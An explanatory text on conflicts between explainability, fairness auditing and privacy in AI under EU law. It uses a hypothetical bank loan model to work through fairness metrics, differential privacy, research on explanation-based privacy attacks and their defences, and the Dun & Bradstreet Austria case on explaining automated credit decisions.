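# Understanding, fairness testing and privacy in AI transparency: how the claims of operators, auditors and data subjects conflict

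## Who wants to see what in an AI system, and why do their demands collide?

Transparency in artificial intelligence means that people can find out how an AI system works, what data its makers trained it on and why it gave a particular output. The people who run a system want to know how well it performs. Auditors want to know whether it treats men and women, or different ethnic groups, alike. The people whose records went into the system may want to know how those records were used, but they also want to keep that information from strangers. European Union law protects all of these interests, chiefly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024.

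The same information can help one of these groups and harm another. A bank that justifies a refusal by describing a similar earlier customer also tells a stranger about that customer's finances. So it makes little sense to ask whether a system is transparent without saying to whom. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, treat transparency partly as a relation between discloser and recipient, in which it matters whether the recipient can understand and use the information. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, had already argued that interpretability depends on the recipient, and listed six roles that people can hold around a machine learning system. Four parties are enough to describe the conflicts over openness.

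### The parties

A hypothetical bank trained a machine learning model on the records of earlier borrowers and now uses it to score 1,000 new loan applicants.

Operators run the system or rely on its output. In lending, they are the loan officers who enter applications and the managers who answer for the losses. They need to know how often the model is wrong and, when a score looks odd, which inputs produced it.

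The auditor tests the system for unequal treatment. The auditor could be a compliance officer inside the bank, a financial regulator or an outside researcher. Auditors need results for whole groups of people, and often old results. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an auditor can investigate a past decision only if the bank stored the decision with its explanation, or can still run the model as it stood on that day. Keeping old versions runnable can be very expensive when a model keeps updating, but storing decisions and explanations means that the bank keeps more data about more people for longer.

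A data subject is an identifiable person whose data the bank processes. Data subjects want to know what data the bank holds on them and how it uses that data. Some also want their records deleted, and to know what deletion would change, they need information about the model that is also hard to get from outside. If an earlier borrower has a record deleted, a neural network trained on it behaves as before until someone retrains it, but a model that looks up the most similar stored cases changes at once.

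The controller, here the bank, is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. It can already see nearly everything, and it mostly wants to keep some of it, such as the scoring method, hidden from others.

*Transparency you can trust* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller as the organisation that processes personal data. The legal definition is slightly wider. Under Article 4 of the GDPR (CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority, *CHAPTER I*), a controller is whoever "determines the purposes and means of the processing of personal data", alone or with others. This can be an individual, such as a self-employed mortgage broker. The person using the system is not necessarily the controller. A loan officer on a bank's payroll, for example, acts under the bank's authority. A firm that handles the data on the bank's behalf, such as a hosting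 company, is a processor.

The AI Act assigns roles according to the product instead of the data. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both. If it buys the model, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but the bank is still the controller of its applicants' data. The Act also uses "operator" as an umbrella term for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and a few others, so even an importer that never uses a system counts as one of its operators. Here the word has its everyday sense.

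Tomsett and colleagues use "data-subjects" for people whose data trained the model and "decision-subjects" for people it makes decisions about. In their loan example, the decision-subject is the applicant, and the data-subjects are prior applicants and anyone else whose data the lender has obtained. Under the GDPR both are data subjects, but their interests differ. The new applicant talks to the bank, receives a decision and may ask for reasons. An explanation to the applicant may draw on the record of an earlier borrower, who receives nothing and may not know that the model exists.

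One person can also have several roles. A driver who follows a route-planning app operates the system, makes the decision and is affected by the result, while other road users supply the location data. A bank employee who applies for a loan there is both an operator and a data subject. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, ask researchers to state separately who requests an explanation, whose record it concerns and who the attacker is, since these may be three people or one. Rules that grant access by role have to account for this overlap, because a curious applicant and a hostile one have the same role and fill in the same form.

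### What the bank's figures show

Of the bank's 1,000 loan applicants, 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B. In group A, 560 people would repay a loan. The bank approves 480 applicants from this group, of whom 448 would repay. In group B, 140 people would repay, and the bank approves 80 applicants, of whom 77 would repay.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 448 | 112 | 560 |
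| Group A, would not repay | 32 | 208 | 240 |
| Group B, would repay | 77 | 63 | 140 |
| Group B, would not repay | 3 | 57 | 60 |

A table like this, which compares a model's decisions with the truth, is called a confusion matrix, and here each group has its own. If approval is the "positive" decision, an applicant who would repay is a true positive if approved and a false negative if refused. An applicant who would not repay is a false positive if approved and a true negative if refused.

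An operator who combines the two groups sees a decent model. It makes the right call on 790 of 1,000 applicants, and 525 of the 560 approved borrowers (about 94%) repay. The operator also sees no problem after splitting the approved loans by group, because 93% of approved borrowers in group A repay and 96% in group B.

The results change when the auditor also counts the people the bank turned away. The simplest fairness measure compares approval rates. The bank approved 480 of 800 applicants in group A (60%) and 80 of 200 in group B (40%). Computer scientists call equal approval rates demographic parity, and the bank misses it by 20 percentage points. A second standard, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. The bank approved 448 of 560 such people in group A (80%) and 77 of 140 in group B (55%), a gap of 25 points. At group A's rate, the bank would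 have approved 112 of the creditworthy people in group B, 35 more than it did.

An auditor can use these gaps to decide where to investigate, but neither proves unlawful discrimination. Exactly 70% of each group would repay, so different repayment rates cannot explain the gaps, but something else might, such as shorter credit histories in group B that give the model less information.

The bank can also satisfy one measure while failing the other. Suppose that only 100 of group B's 200 applicants would repay, and that the bank approved repayers at the same rate in both groups, and likewise non-repayers. It would approve 80 of B's repayers and about 13 of its non-repayers, for an approval rate of roughly 47% against group A's 60%. This would satisfy equal opportunity but not demographic parity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes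 in passing the general problem that some notions of fairness are incompatible. An auditor therefore has to choose a measure, and the choice determines what data the audit needs.

To calculate approval rates, the auditor needs each applicant's group and the bank's decision. To calculate approval rates among repayers, the auditor also needs to know who would have repaid, which no real bank knows about the people it refused. A bank that grants 560 loans sees who repays them but learns nothing direct about the other 440 applicants. The invented figures do not reflect this gap. A real audit has to fill it with estimates or with records from elsewhere, such as how refused applicants fared with other lenders, and that requires still more personal data.

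A single applicant cannot see this pattern, which appears only across the whole table. A refused creditworthy member of group B sees one refusal, as does each of the 112 refused creditworthy members of group A. This is a good reason to take seriously the main claim of Söderlund (2025), in *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis on EU law. Söderlund separates transparency for individuals from transparency for oversight bodies, and argues that enforcement depends above all on the second. Söderlund acknowledges the weak point, that the authorities need resources, independence and the will to use their powers. Individual explanations still matter because a refused applicant wants to understand their own case and perhaps contest it, and a regulator's table cannot help with that.

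### Personal, pseudonymised and anonymous data

How much of that table the bank may compile, and who it may show it to, depends on the legal status of the records used to build it.

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A row with a postcode, a birth date and a salary but no name is personal data if those details identify one individual, alone or combined with other information.

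Article 9 of the GDPR gives stricter protection to special categories of personal data. These are data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, political views, religion or philosophical convictions, and membership of a trade union, as well as genetic data and any biometric data used to identify someone. These categories only partly overlap with the protected attributes of discrimination law, the characteristics on which unequal treatment is unlawful. Sex, for example, is a protected attribute but not a special category. The auditor's task is therefore much easier if the bank's groups A and B are men and women than if they are two ethnic groups.

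To pseudonymise personal data, an organisation removes the direct link to each person and keeps the information needed to restore that link separate and secure. The bank might replace each name with a code and lock away the list that matches codes to names. The records are still personal data for the bank, because it has the list.

Anonymous data do not relate to an identified or identifiable person, and the GDPR does not apply to them. The line between anonymous and personal data is still unsettled. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for public consultation in July 2026. Two law firms' summaries cover the points that matter most for audits. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the draft follows the EU Court of Justice's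 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* in treating anonymity as relative, so the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. The risk of identification need not be zero. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026) gives the threshold as an insignificant likelihood, which may be met where identification is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would break the law. A contractual promise not to identify anyone carries less weight than a legal ban.

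Suppose the bank gives an outside auditor a file with codes, group labels and decisions, and keeps the list of names. The file is personal data for the bank, but it may be anonymous for the auditor if the auditor cannot realistically identify the people in it. The auditor would also like to have postcode and income to find out why group B fares worse, but each added column makes it less certain that the file is anonymous.

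The existing definition of personal data still applies, but a change is being negotiated. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment under which data would not always count as personal just because someone could identify the person. The member states rejected the change in their negotiating position of October 2026, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position at that point.

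### Differential privacy

The result of the legal test depends on what a particular party could do with particular data, and it may change when someone can match that data against a new dataset. Computer scientists have a different standard, which holds whatever else an attacker knows. It applies to the procedure that produces a release, such as a published approval rate or a trained model.

Let $M$ be a procedure with some randomness in it, typically because it adds random noise to its results. Let $D$ be a dataset and $D'$ the same dataset without one person's record. The procedure satisfies differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

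$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S],$$

and if the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. In words, the presence or absence of any one person can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the factor is 1, so the output does not depend on anyone's record and is useless. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor is about 1.1, at $\varepsilon = 1$ about 2.7, and at $\varepsilon = 5$ about 148.

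These factors limit how sure an attacker can become that a certain borrower's record was in the bank's training data. If the attacker starts out 50% sure and then studies the released model, training with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ keeps their confidence to at most about 52%. The limit rises to 73% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and to above 99% at $\varepsilon = 5$, where the guarantee rules out very little. A claim that a system "uses differential privacy" therefore means little without the value of $\varepsilon$. These values also add up across releases, so ten releases about the same people at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each can total as much as $\varepsilon = 1$.

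Differential privacy does not hide facts about groups. If the bank publishes that it approves 55% of group B's repayers, everyone learns something about how a member of group B is likely to fare, but they would have learned nearly the same thing without that member's record. In principle this suits fairness testing, which relies on such group facts. In practice the noise distorts results for 200 people more than results for 800.

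### Three conflicts

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026), a position paper, argues that these conflicts are built in rather than accidents of clumsy design. According to the paper, aims such as fairness, privacy and explainability each require a system to stay stable under a different set of changes, and trade-offs become unavoidable when those requirements clash. Differential privacy, for example, requires the output to stay nearly the same when one record is removed. The paper proposes modelling causes explicitly to soften or resolve the trade-offs. That could well improve how a model behaves, but it would not settle who may look at which records, which is a good part of the dispute at the bank.

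The first conflict is between explanation and privacy. A refused loan applicant asks why, and the bank wants to give a useful answer. The most obvious privacy risk comes from explaining by analogy, where the bank points to a similar earlier case and may reveal that borrower's details. Tomsett and colleagues suggest withholding such explanations from some roles for this reason. Even a list of which inputs counted most, or the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, reveals more about the model than a bare "no", and attackers can sometimes use it to work out whose records trained the model. The applicant's consent does not solve the problem, because the risk falls on earlier borrowers.

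Fairness testing also conflicts with privacy at an earlier stage, because filling in the table requires knowing who belongs to group A and who to group B. A bank that never asks about ethnicity cannot split its 560 approvals and 440 refusals by group. If it does ask, it holds a special category of data on every applicant, which could leak or which a loan officer could misuse. EU law treats the detection of bias as a substantial public interest, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, permits the use of such data for this purpose only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. Publishing the results could also identify individuals, because small groups produce small cells. Only three approved applicants in group B would not repay, so if the bank breaks the table down by branch, a cell may contain one person whom the neighbours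 could name.

The same people can have an interest in both fairness testing and privacy. The 63 creditworthy members of group B whom the bank refused have the most to gain from an audit, but to get one they must let somebody record the attribute they may have most reason to hide.

The third conflict concerns the controller's own secrets. The refused applicant wants to know how to get a better score, and the auditor wants to examine the model itself. The bank has reason to resist both, because its scoring method is worth money to competitors and because applicants who know the method might game it, for example by changing whatever the model measures without becoming more likely to repay. Tomsett and colleagues list both concerns and propose different levels of access for different roles. This works fairly well for a regulator, who can inspect a model without publishing it, but less well for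 the applicant, who would get the least access. The bank can also cite its earlier borrowers' privacy as a reason to keep the model closed, and an applicant can't check whether that is the real reason.

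## What can an explanation of a model reveal about the people in its data?

Some kinds of explanation reveal far more about earlier borrowers than others, so whether those borrowers' privacy gives the bank a good reason to withhold an explanation depends on the kind.

### What each kind of explanation discloses

Many explanations give each input a weight, and the two best-known methods for doing this are SHAP and LIME. SHAP measures how much the prediction changes when an input is added to a set of other inputs, and averages this over all possible sets. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. Either method might show that missed payments lowered the applicant's score by 0.12.

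A gradient measures how fast the model's score changes when each input changes slightly. Software can calculate it directly from the model's internal weights. In *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 57 studies, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) note that many commercial platforms offer explanations that give each input a numerical score, although ordinary users find them hard to understand. The exact numbers may therefore be more useful to an attacker than to the applicant.

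Counterfactual explanations are easier to use. They describe a small change that would reverse the decision, such as an income of €40,000 instead of €30,000. They also reveal a point very close to the boundary between refusal and approval.

Some explanations list the training records that most influenced a prediction. A method by Koh and Liang (2017) estimates how the model's error on a case would change if any one training record were removed, and returns the records with the largest effect. Like an explanation by analogy, this discloses other people's data directly.

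All of these explain one decision at a time. A global surrogate is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that imitates the complicated one for all applicants. Once the bank publishes it, anyone can study it for as long as they like.

### How one gradient gives away a linear model

Suppose the bank scores applicants with the formula

$$f(x) = 0.50 + 0.004\,x_1 - 0.10\,x_2 + 0.01\,x_3,$$

where $x_1$ is annual income in thousands of euros, $x_2$ is the number of missed payments and $x_3$ is years in the current job. It approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. An applicant with an income of €30,000, two missed payments and four years in the job scores 0.46 and gets a refusal.

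The gradient for this applicant is $(0.004, -0.10, 0.01)$, which is the full list of weights. It is the same for every other applicant, because in a linear model an extra thousand euros always adds the same amount. With this one explanation and their score of 0.46, the applicant can recover the whole formula. Their inputs contribute $0.12 - 0.20 + 0.04 = -0.04$ to the score, so the constant is 0.50.

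Without the gradient, the applicant would need the scores of four suitably different applicants to solve for the four unknown numbers. For a model with 600 inputs, the applicant would need 601 scores. If the bank gave only approvals and refusals, the applicant would need many more results.

An exact counterfactual can disclose nearly as much. If the bank always returned the nearest point that would be approved, by straight-line distance, the changes it suggested would be proportional to the weights.

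A neural network's gradient varies from case to case, so an attacker can't copy the network from one gradient, but gradients still greatly reduce the number of queries needed. In an experiment by Milli and colleagues (2019), which Oksuz and colleagues describe, a copy of a network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 queries using labels alone. For larger image models, gradients reduced the number of queries roughly tenfold. Aïvodji and colleagues used counterfactuals to copy a model that predicts income from census data, and their copy agreed with the original in about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries. Later researchers recovered exact copies of decision trees.

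Copying the model mainly threatens the bank's trade secret. The weights in the linear example don't identify any borrower. But an attacker with a good copy can run further attacks on it without the bank noticing.

### Working backwards from a report to a person

An explanation can also reveal the data of the person who received it. In a linear model, the standard SHAP value of an input is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. If the average income is €45,000, the SHAP value of income for the refused applicant is $0.004 \times (30 - 45) = -0.06$. Someone who finds the report and knows the weight and the average can calculate the applicant's income as $45 - 0.06/0.004 = 30$, or €30,000, even though the report doesn't state it.

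Toma and Kikuchi proved that inputs to a linear regression can be recovered exactly from exact SHAP values. Luo and colleagues showed that approximate recovery works more widely. They sent their own inputs to services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, learned how inputs relate to SHAP values, and estimated the inputs behind other people's reports. Oksuz and colleagues stress that the victim of such an attack need not be in the training data, so protecting the earlier borrowers in that data does not protect a new applicant whose explanation letter is stolen.

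The same review covers an attack by Duddu and Boutet that infers race or sex from explanations. The attack worked even when the model had never used that attribute, because other inputs were related to it. So explanations from a bank that never asks about ethnicity may still indicate it.

### Recognising a training record

Membership inference targets the earlier borrowers. The attacker already has someone's record and wants to know whether the bank trained its model on it. Membership can itself be sensitive. If the bank trained a model only on customers who had restructured their debts, an attacker who learned that a person's record was used would also learn that the person had restructured their debts.

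The attack relies on models often behaving differently on records they were trained on than on new ones. Training reduces the model's error on each training record, which tends to push the decision boundary away from these records. Far from the boundary, small changes to the inputs hardly affect the prediction, so the gradient is small in every direction. New records are more often close to the boundary, where gradients are larger. A small gradient therefore suggests that a record was in the training data, as does a long distance from the record to its counterfactual. The gradient of the linear formula above gives no such clue because it is the same for everyone.

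Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) ran the first extensive test of this idea in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*. They used six datasets: shopping histories, Texas hospital stays, records of diabetic patients, US census data and two collections of small photographs. They drew random subsets from each dataset, trained a model on half of each subset, and used the attack to classify the subset's records as members or non-members of the training data. Random guessing would be right half the time. They ran 100 attacks per dataset.

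Their rule was simple. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of weights that explains the prediction for record $x$, the attacker calls $x$ a member when

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi(x)) \le \tau,$$

that is, when the weights vary little. To choose the threshold $\tau$, the attacker can train "shadow models", which are imitations of the target built on similar data. Three shadow models per attack did almost as well as the best possible threshold.

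The attack on gradients worked for the shopping and Texas hospital data, which have 600 and 6,170 inputs per record. The models trained on these datasets had partly memorised them. The hospital model was right on 98% of training records but only 52% of new ones. The attack did no better than guessing on the census and diabetic patient data, where the models were about as accurate on new records as on training records. It also failed on the photographs, where gradients vary too much from image to image. A loan model with a few dozen inputs and many thousands of borrowers probably resembles the census model more than the hospital model.

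Shokri and colleagues also tested whether explanations help an attacker who has other information. An attacker who knows the correct answer for a record can calculate the model's error on it, and a low error is a sign that the record was in the training data. Combining this error with the prediction and the explanation worked no better than using the strongest of the three alone.

LIME withstood the attack, and so did SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input. But the researchers cautioned that both methods probe the model with artificial inputs unlike its training data, so they may fail to show what it has memorised, which would make their explanations worse. Later attacks have been more successful. Liu and colleagues (2024) used LIME, SHAP and five other methods to decide which parts of an image to alter, then measured how quickly the model lost confidence.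 On a popular set of photographs, their attack ranked a random member of the training data above a random non-member more than 90% of the time.

### Minority records

The 2019 experiments on minorities tested explanations that consist of influential training records rather than gradients. Shokri and colleagues trained simple models on 2,000 records each and requested explanations for those same records. If a record is among those returned to explain it, the attacker knows for certain that it was in the training data.

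When each explanation listed five records, this happened for 63% of the diabetic patients. It happened for 70% of Asian Americans and for all children under ten, who made up 0.2% of the data. Black patients were slightly more exposed than white patients (66% compared with 62%), but Hispanic patients were not (61%). In the census data, it happened for 40% of Asian and Pacific Islander records, compared with 21% overall.

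Unusual records influence a model more because few others resemble them, but belonging to a small group does not always make a record more influential. In the census data, only 16% of Black people's records came up in explanations, and only 1% of those of people under 20. The model had to predict high income, which almost nobody under 20 has, so it could learn the pattern without relying on individual young people. The researchers called these findings preliminary, and some groups in the sample are very small, with only about four children (0.2%) among 2,000 records.

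The attacker can also try to collect the whole training set by choosing new queries for which the records already found have no influence. This method recovered 1,790 of 1,800 images of dogs and fish, but only about 4% of the hospital records and 5% of the census records.

### How much does the explanation itself add?

By August 2026 there were enough attacks for Oksuz and colleagues to compare 25 studies. Thirteen concern copying a model, nine membership inference and four the reconstruction of private data, with one study in two of these groups. The review distinguishes five ways in which an attacker can obtain an explanation. They call for different precautions:

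| How the attacker gets it | Example at the bank | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| The service returns it | The attacker applies for loans and reads the reasons | Less detailed explanations, limits on queries |
| The attacker derives it from predictions | The attacker trains a copy on the bank's scores and explains the copy | Protection of the scores as well |
| Someone else's explanation leaks | A thief reads a neighbour's refusal letter | Secure storage, early deletion |
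| Insiders have special access | An employee misuses a debugging tool that traces predictions to training records | Restricted access to models and training data |
| The bank publishes a global surrogate | Anyone downloads a decision tree that imitates the model | Privacy tests before publication |

The review also proposes a formula for what an explanation contributes to an attack:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q).$$

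Here $M$ is the success of attack $A$, $o$ is the model's prediction, $e$ the explanation, $K$ what the attacker already knows and $Q$ the number of queries allowed. The two terms must differ only in whether the attacker has the explanation. In an experiment by Ezzeddine and colleagues on recordings of brain activity, counterfactuals raised the accuracy of membership inference from 58% to 77%, so $\Delta_{\mathrm{XAI}}$ was 19 percentage points.

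Many headline results do not pass this test. The attack by Liu and colleagues also beat older ones when it altered parts of the image without using an explanation, so much of its success came from the attack method. When Shokri and colleagues gave the attacker the model's error, the explanation added almost nothing.

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is uniformly unsafe. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022), for example, inferred membership from counterfactuals fairly well on one dataset of home-equity credit lines, but in several tests on census and diabetes data their results were close to guessing. More detail does not always help the attacker. Smoothed gradients were useful for copying some image models but much less useful for others. The risk depends on whether the explanation retains the particular number that an attack needs.

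### Attacks outside the laboratory

Laboratory attackers usually have three advantages: complete records of the people they are looking for, plenty of similar data, and a pool of candidates half of whom really are members. The share of members in the pool greatly affects how often the attack is right. On the credit-line data, the attack by Pawelczyk and colleagues correctly flagged 5.13% of members and wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. With 5,000 members among 10,000 candidates, it would flag about 257 members and 50 non-members, so 84% of the people flagged would be members. With 100 members among 10,000, it would flag about five members and 99 non-members.

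An attacker who needs only a few victims can succeed more often by choosing records that look easy to recognise. Oksuz and colleagues describe one such attack, though it covers far fewer people. People with unusual records are therefore at greater risk than the average success rate suggests.

Attacking leaked reports and copying a model are more practical than inferring who was in the training data, because they do not depend on the model having memorised that data. Luo and colleagues tested their attack on commercial services. The bank should probably worry more about stored SHAP reports, and about explanations that include real borrowers' records, than about someone using a rough list of reasons to infer membership. There is much less evidence about chatbots and other text systems, because nearly all the experiments use tables or images.

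### Coarser explanations and restricted access

The bank could protect against this by rounding the weights, naming only the main reasons or offering one counterfactual instead of several, though the law may limit how much it can withhold. Several counterfactuals give a customer more choice, but they also reveal more of the decision boundary to an attacker.

Slightly distorting an explanation may give no protection. In one test that Oksuz and colleagues report, small distortions changed the accuracy of the attacker's copy of the model by at most 0.65 percentage points. Protecting only the model's confidence scores does not help either. A defence called MemGuard adds noise to those scores, but when Liu and colleagues attacked through the unprotected explanations, they still ranked members of the training data above non-members at least 87% of the time.

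Limiting the number of queries slows down copying, at least by an attacker with a single account. An attacker with several accounts can divide the queries among them, and better explanations reduce the number of queries needed. If the bank gave out exact gradients, no limit would protect the linear formula above, because the first honest request would reveal it.

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the parts of an explanation that reveal whether an example was in the training data, and keep the rest. For methods with adjustable settings, such as SHAP and LIME, the software searches for settings that leak less. For plain gradients, it caps extreme weights, sets very small ones to zero and adds random noise. The researchers tested 15 explanation methods on three sets of images. They measured what share of the training images an attacker could identify while wrongly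 flagging only 0.1% of other images. Random guessing at that error rate would identify 0.1% of the training images.

The hardening cut this leakage by between 46.5% and 95% and reduced usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. On one set of photographs, leakage through SHAP fell from 5.04% of members to zero. Anchors, a method that finds a set of inputs sufficient to fix the prediction, still leaked at rates of 14% and 20% on two of the datasets.

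There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. "Usefulness" here means that an explanation changes little when the input changes slightly, so a meaningless explanation that never changed would get a perfect score. The software also tunes its settings against a particular attack, and a different one might still succeed. That attack had an unusual advantage because its non-members came from a different source than the training data, so it may partly have learned to tell two kinds of image apart. When Ben Hmida and colleagues used the ordinary set-up, with members and non-members of the same kind, seven methods leaked only 0.07% to 0.52% of members before any hardening. The hardening may still be worthwhile, since it requires no retraining, but it doesn't guarantee protection.

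### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ also limits how much a person's record can raise the probability that an attacker says "member". So the attacker's rate of correct accusations (TPR) and rate of false ones (FPR) obey

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \mathrm{FPR}.$$

If the attacker accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, they can identify at most 0.27% of members at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.74% at $\varepsilon = 2$. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the formula gives a bound above 100%, which places no limit on the attacker. Practical versions also allow a small extra probability of failure, called delta.

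Oksuz and colleagues point out that an explanation calculated only from a differentially private model cannot weaken the model's privacy guarantee. *Explanations Leak* (2026) reports that releasing counterfactuals can substantially weaken the protection of private training. These findings can both be true because the guarantee limits how successful an attack can be, and real attacks usually fall well short of that limit. Counterfactuals can bring an attack closer to the limit without exceeding it. However, the guarantee does not apply if the explanation uses the training records again, for instance by presenting a real borrower as the counterfactual.

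In experiments, the protection is often stronger than the formula guarantees. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, 2024) used the overall size of image models' explanations to identify members of the training data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their best attack identified about 9% of members on one dataset and 21% on another. After private fine-tuning with $\varepsilon$ between 0.5 and 8, the attack did little better than guessing, and the models remained accurate. Huang and colleagues did not check whether the explanations were still useful.

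Studies disagree on whether private training makes explanations worse. Liu and colleagues found that it could badly damage both predictions and explanations, while *Explanations Leak* finds that explanations need not get worse. The data used to build an explanation may also need protection, which can make the explanation less useful. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Taming the Triangle*, a review of conflicts between fairness, interpretability and privacy, describe explanations meant to find the inputs behind a group disparity. For minority groups, these explanations needed so much noise that they became much less useful. Auditors would then have the most trouble finding discrimination against the groups most likely to face it.

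Private training protects only training records, so it does not stop a thief from working out an applicant's income from a leaked report. It also does not prevent anyone from copying the model.

### Why private training can cost small groups more accuracy

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and each record used in a step shifts the weights in the direction that would reduce the model's error on that record. DP-SGD, the usual method for private training, limits the size of each record's contribution and adds random noise to the total.

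Suppose that 800 records from group A each pull the model in one direction with a strength of 0.8, and 200 records from group B each pull it in the opposite direction with a strength of 4, because the model still fits them badly. Without privacy protection, group B's total pull of 800 exceeds group A's 640, so the model improves for group B. If the privacy method caps each pull at 1, group A's total stays at 640 but group B's falls to 200, so the model moves further towards group A. The added noise also affects group B more, because its total is now smaller.

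Bagdasaryan and colleagues first showed in 2019 that private training reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups, including people with darker skin. They used photographs of faces and the text of tweets, among other data. Later researchers found that this can happen when groups are only slightly unequal in size. Even a large group can lose more accuracy than others if its records would change the model more during training, because private training limits how much each record can change it. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) supports this with a mathematical analysis of simple networks. It attributes unequal errors to this limit, unequal group sizes and differences in how strongly the groups' features show up in the data.

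De Oliveira and colleagues (2023) suggested that much of the harm was avoidable. Earlier experiments had trained private models with settings, such as the size of each training step, that were chosen for ordinary models. The researchers found that group disparities need not grow when the settings are chosen for private training.

Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested this with up to 384 combinations of settings per dataset, mostly at $\varepsilon = 5$. Better settings often improved the balance of accuracy and fairness, but they did not reliably remove the unequal loss. Trying many settings on private data also weakens the privacy protection. The results depended on the dataset and the measure. For census data, private training widened the gap in accuracy between men and women, but not the gap in how well the model ranked people. A modified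 training method designed to prevent this unequal loss was also sensitive to the settings. A bank would therefore need to measure whether its own privately trained model was fair.

The protection can also be unequal. The formula sets the same maximum risk for everyone, but actual attacks may come closer to that maximum for some groups. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) proposes a version of DP-SGD that narrows these differences. In over 90% of cases, it did so without raising the risk for the better-protected groups. This version may slightly reduce accuracy, and it does not correct unfair predictions.

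### Can making a model fairer expose minorities?

Private training can make a model less fair, and training for fairness might also weaken privacy. To make a model as accurate for a small group as for everyone else, developers must give each of that group's records more influence, and the model may then memorise them. Ferry and colleagues report experiments in which fairness constraints raised the risk of membership inference most for disadvantaged groups, especially when the original model had been very unfair.

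Strict differential privacy also conflicts in theory with a guarantee of fairness. It requires that any model that could result from one dataset have some chance of resulting from any other, because changing one record at a time turns the first dataset into the second. But a model that treats two groups equally on one dataset will usually treat them unequally on some other. A private algorithm that always returns a fair model could therefore only return one that gives everybody the same answer. Private algorithms can still produce approximately fair models with high probability.

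Newer experiments suggest that the conflict is less consistent in practice than earlier ones implied. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova et al., 2026) tested five ways of making models fairer on ten versions of six datasets, plus an artificial dataset, and repeated each experiment 20 times. Some of these methods change the training data, one changes the training process and one adjusts the finished predictions. The paper measured the success of three membership attacks separately for each group.

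Fairness methods increased the risk in some cases but not in others, depending on the type of model, the size of the group and the method. Differential privacy reliably reduced the risk, but its effect on accuracy varied widely between groups. For some, often underrepresented ones, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. Many of these differences did not show up in overall averages. A bank that wants to know whether its model exposes group B more than group A therefore has to run the attack on each group separately, which requires knowing which group each borrower belongs to.

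## How much must a refused person be told when the method is secret?

In the EU, a bank must explain a decision that a computer made alone, even if the bank worries about what the explanation might leak or its scoring method is a trade secret. The leading case began with an Austrian woman who wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month.

### The refused phone contract

A phone operator refused a woman a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice's judgment on her case, refers to her as CK and recounts how she tried to find out why she was refused.

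CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had sent CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This information suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the phone operator had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

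In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR. It should have explained the score, or at least given adequate reasons why it could not. The ruling became final, but the agency sent CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court now had to work out exactly what the agency owed her, and it appointed an expert, who listed four things:

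- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value, for example which ages counted alike

The expert added a fifth item so that CK could check the other four. The agency should also list the scores it had produced for other people with the same calculation rule in the six months before and after hers.

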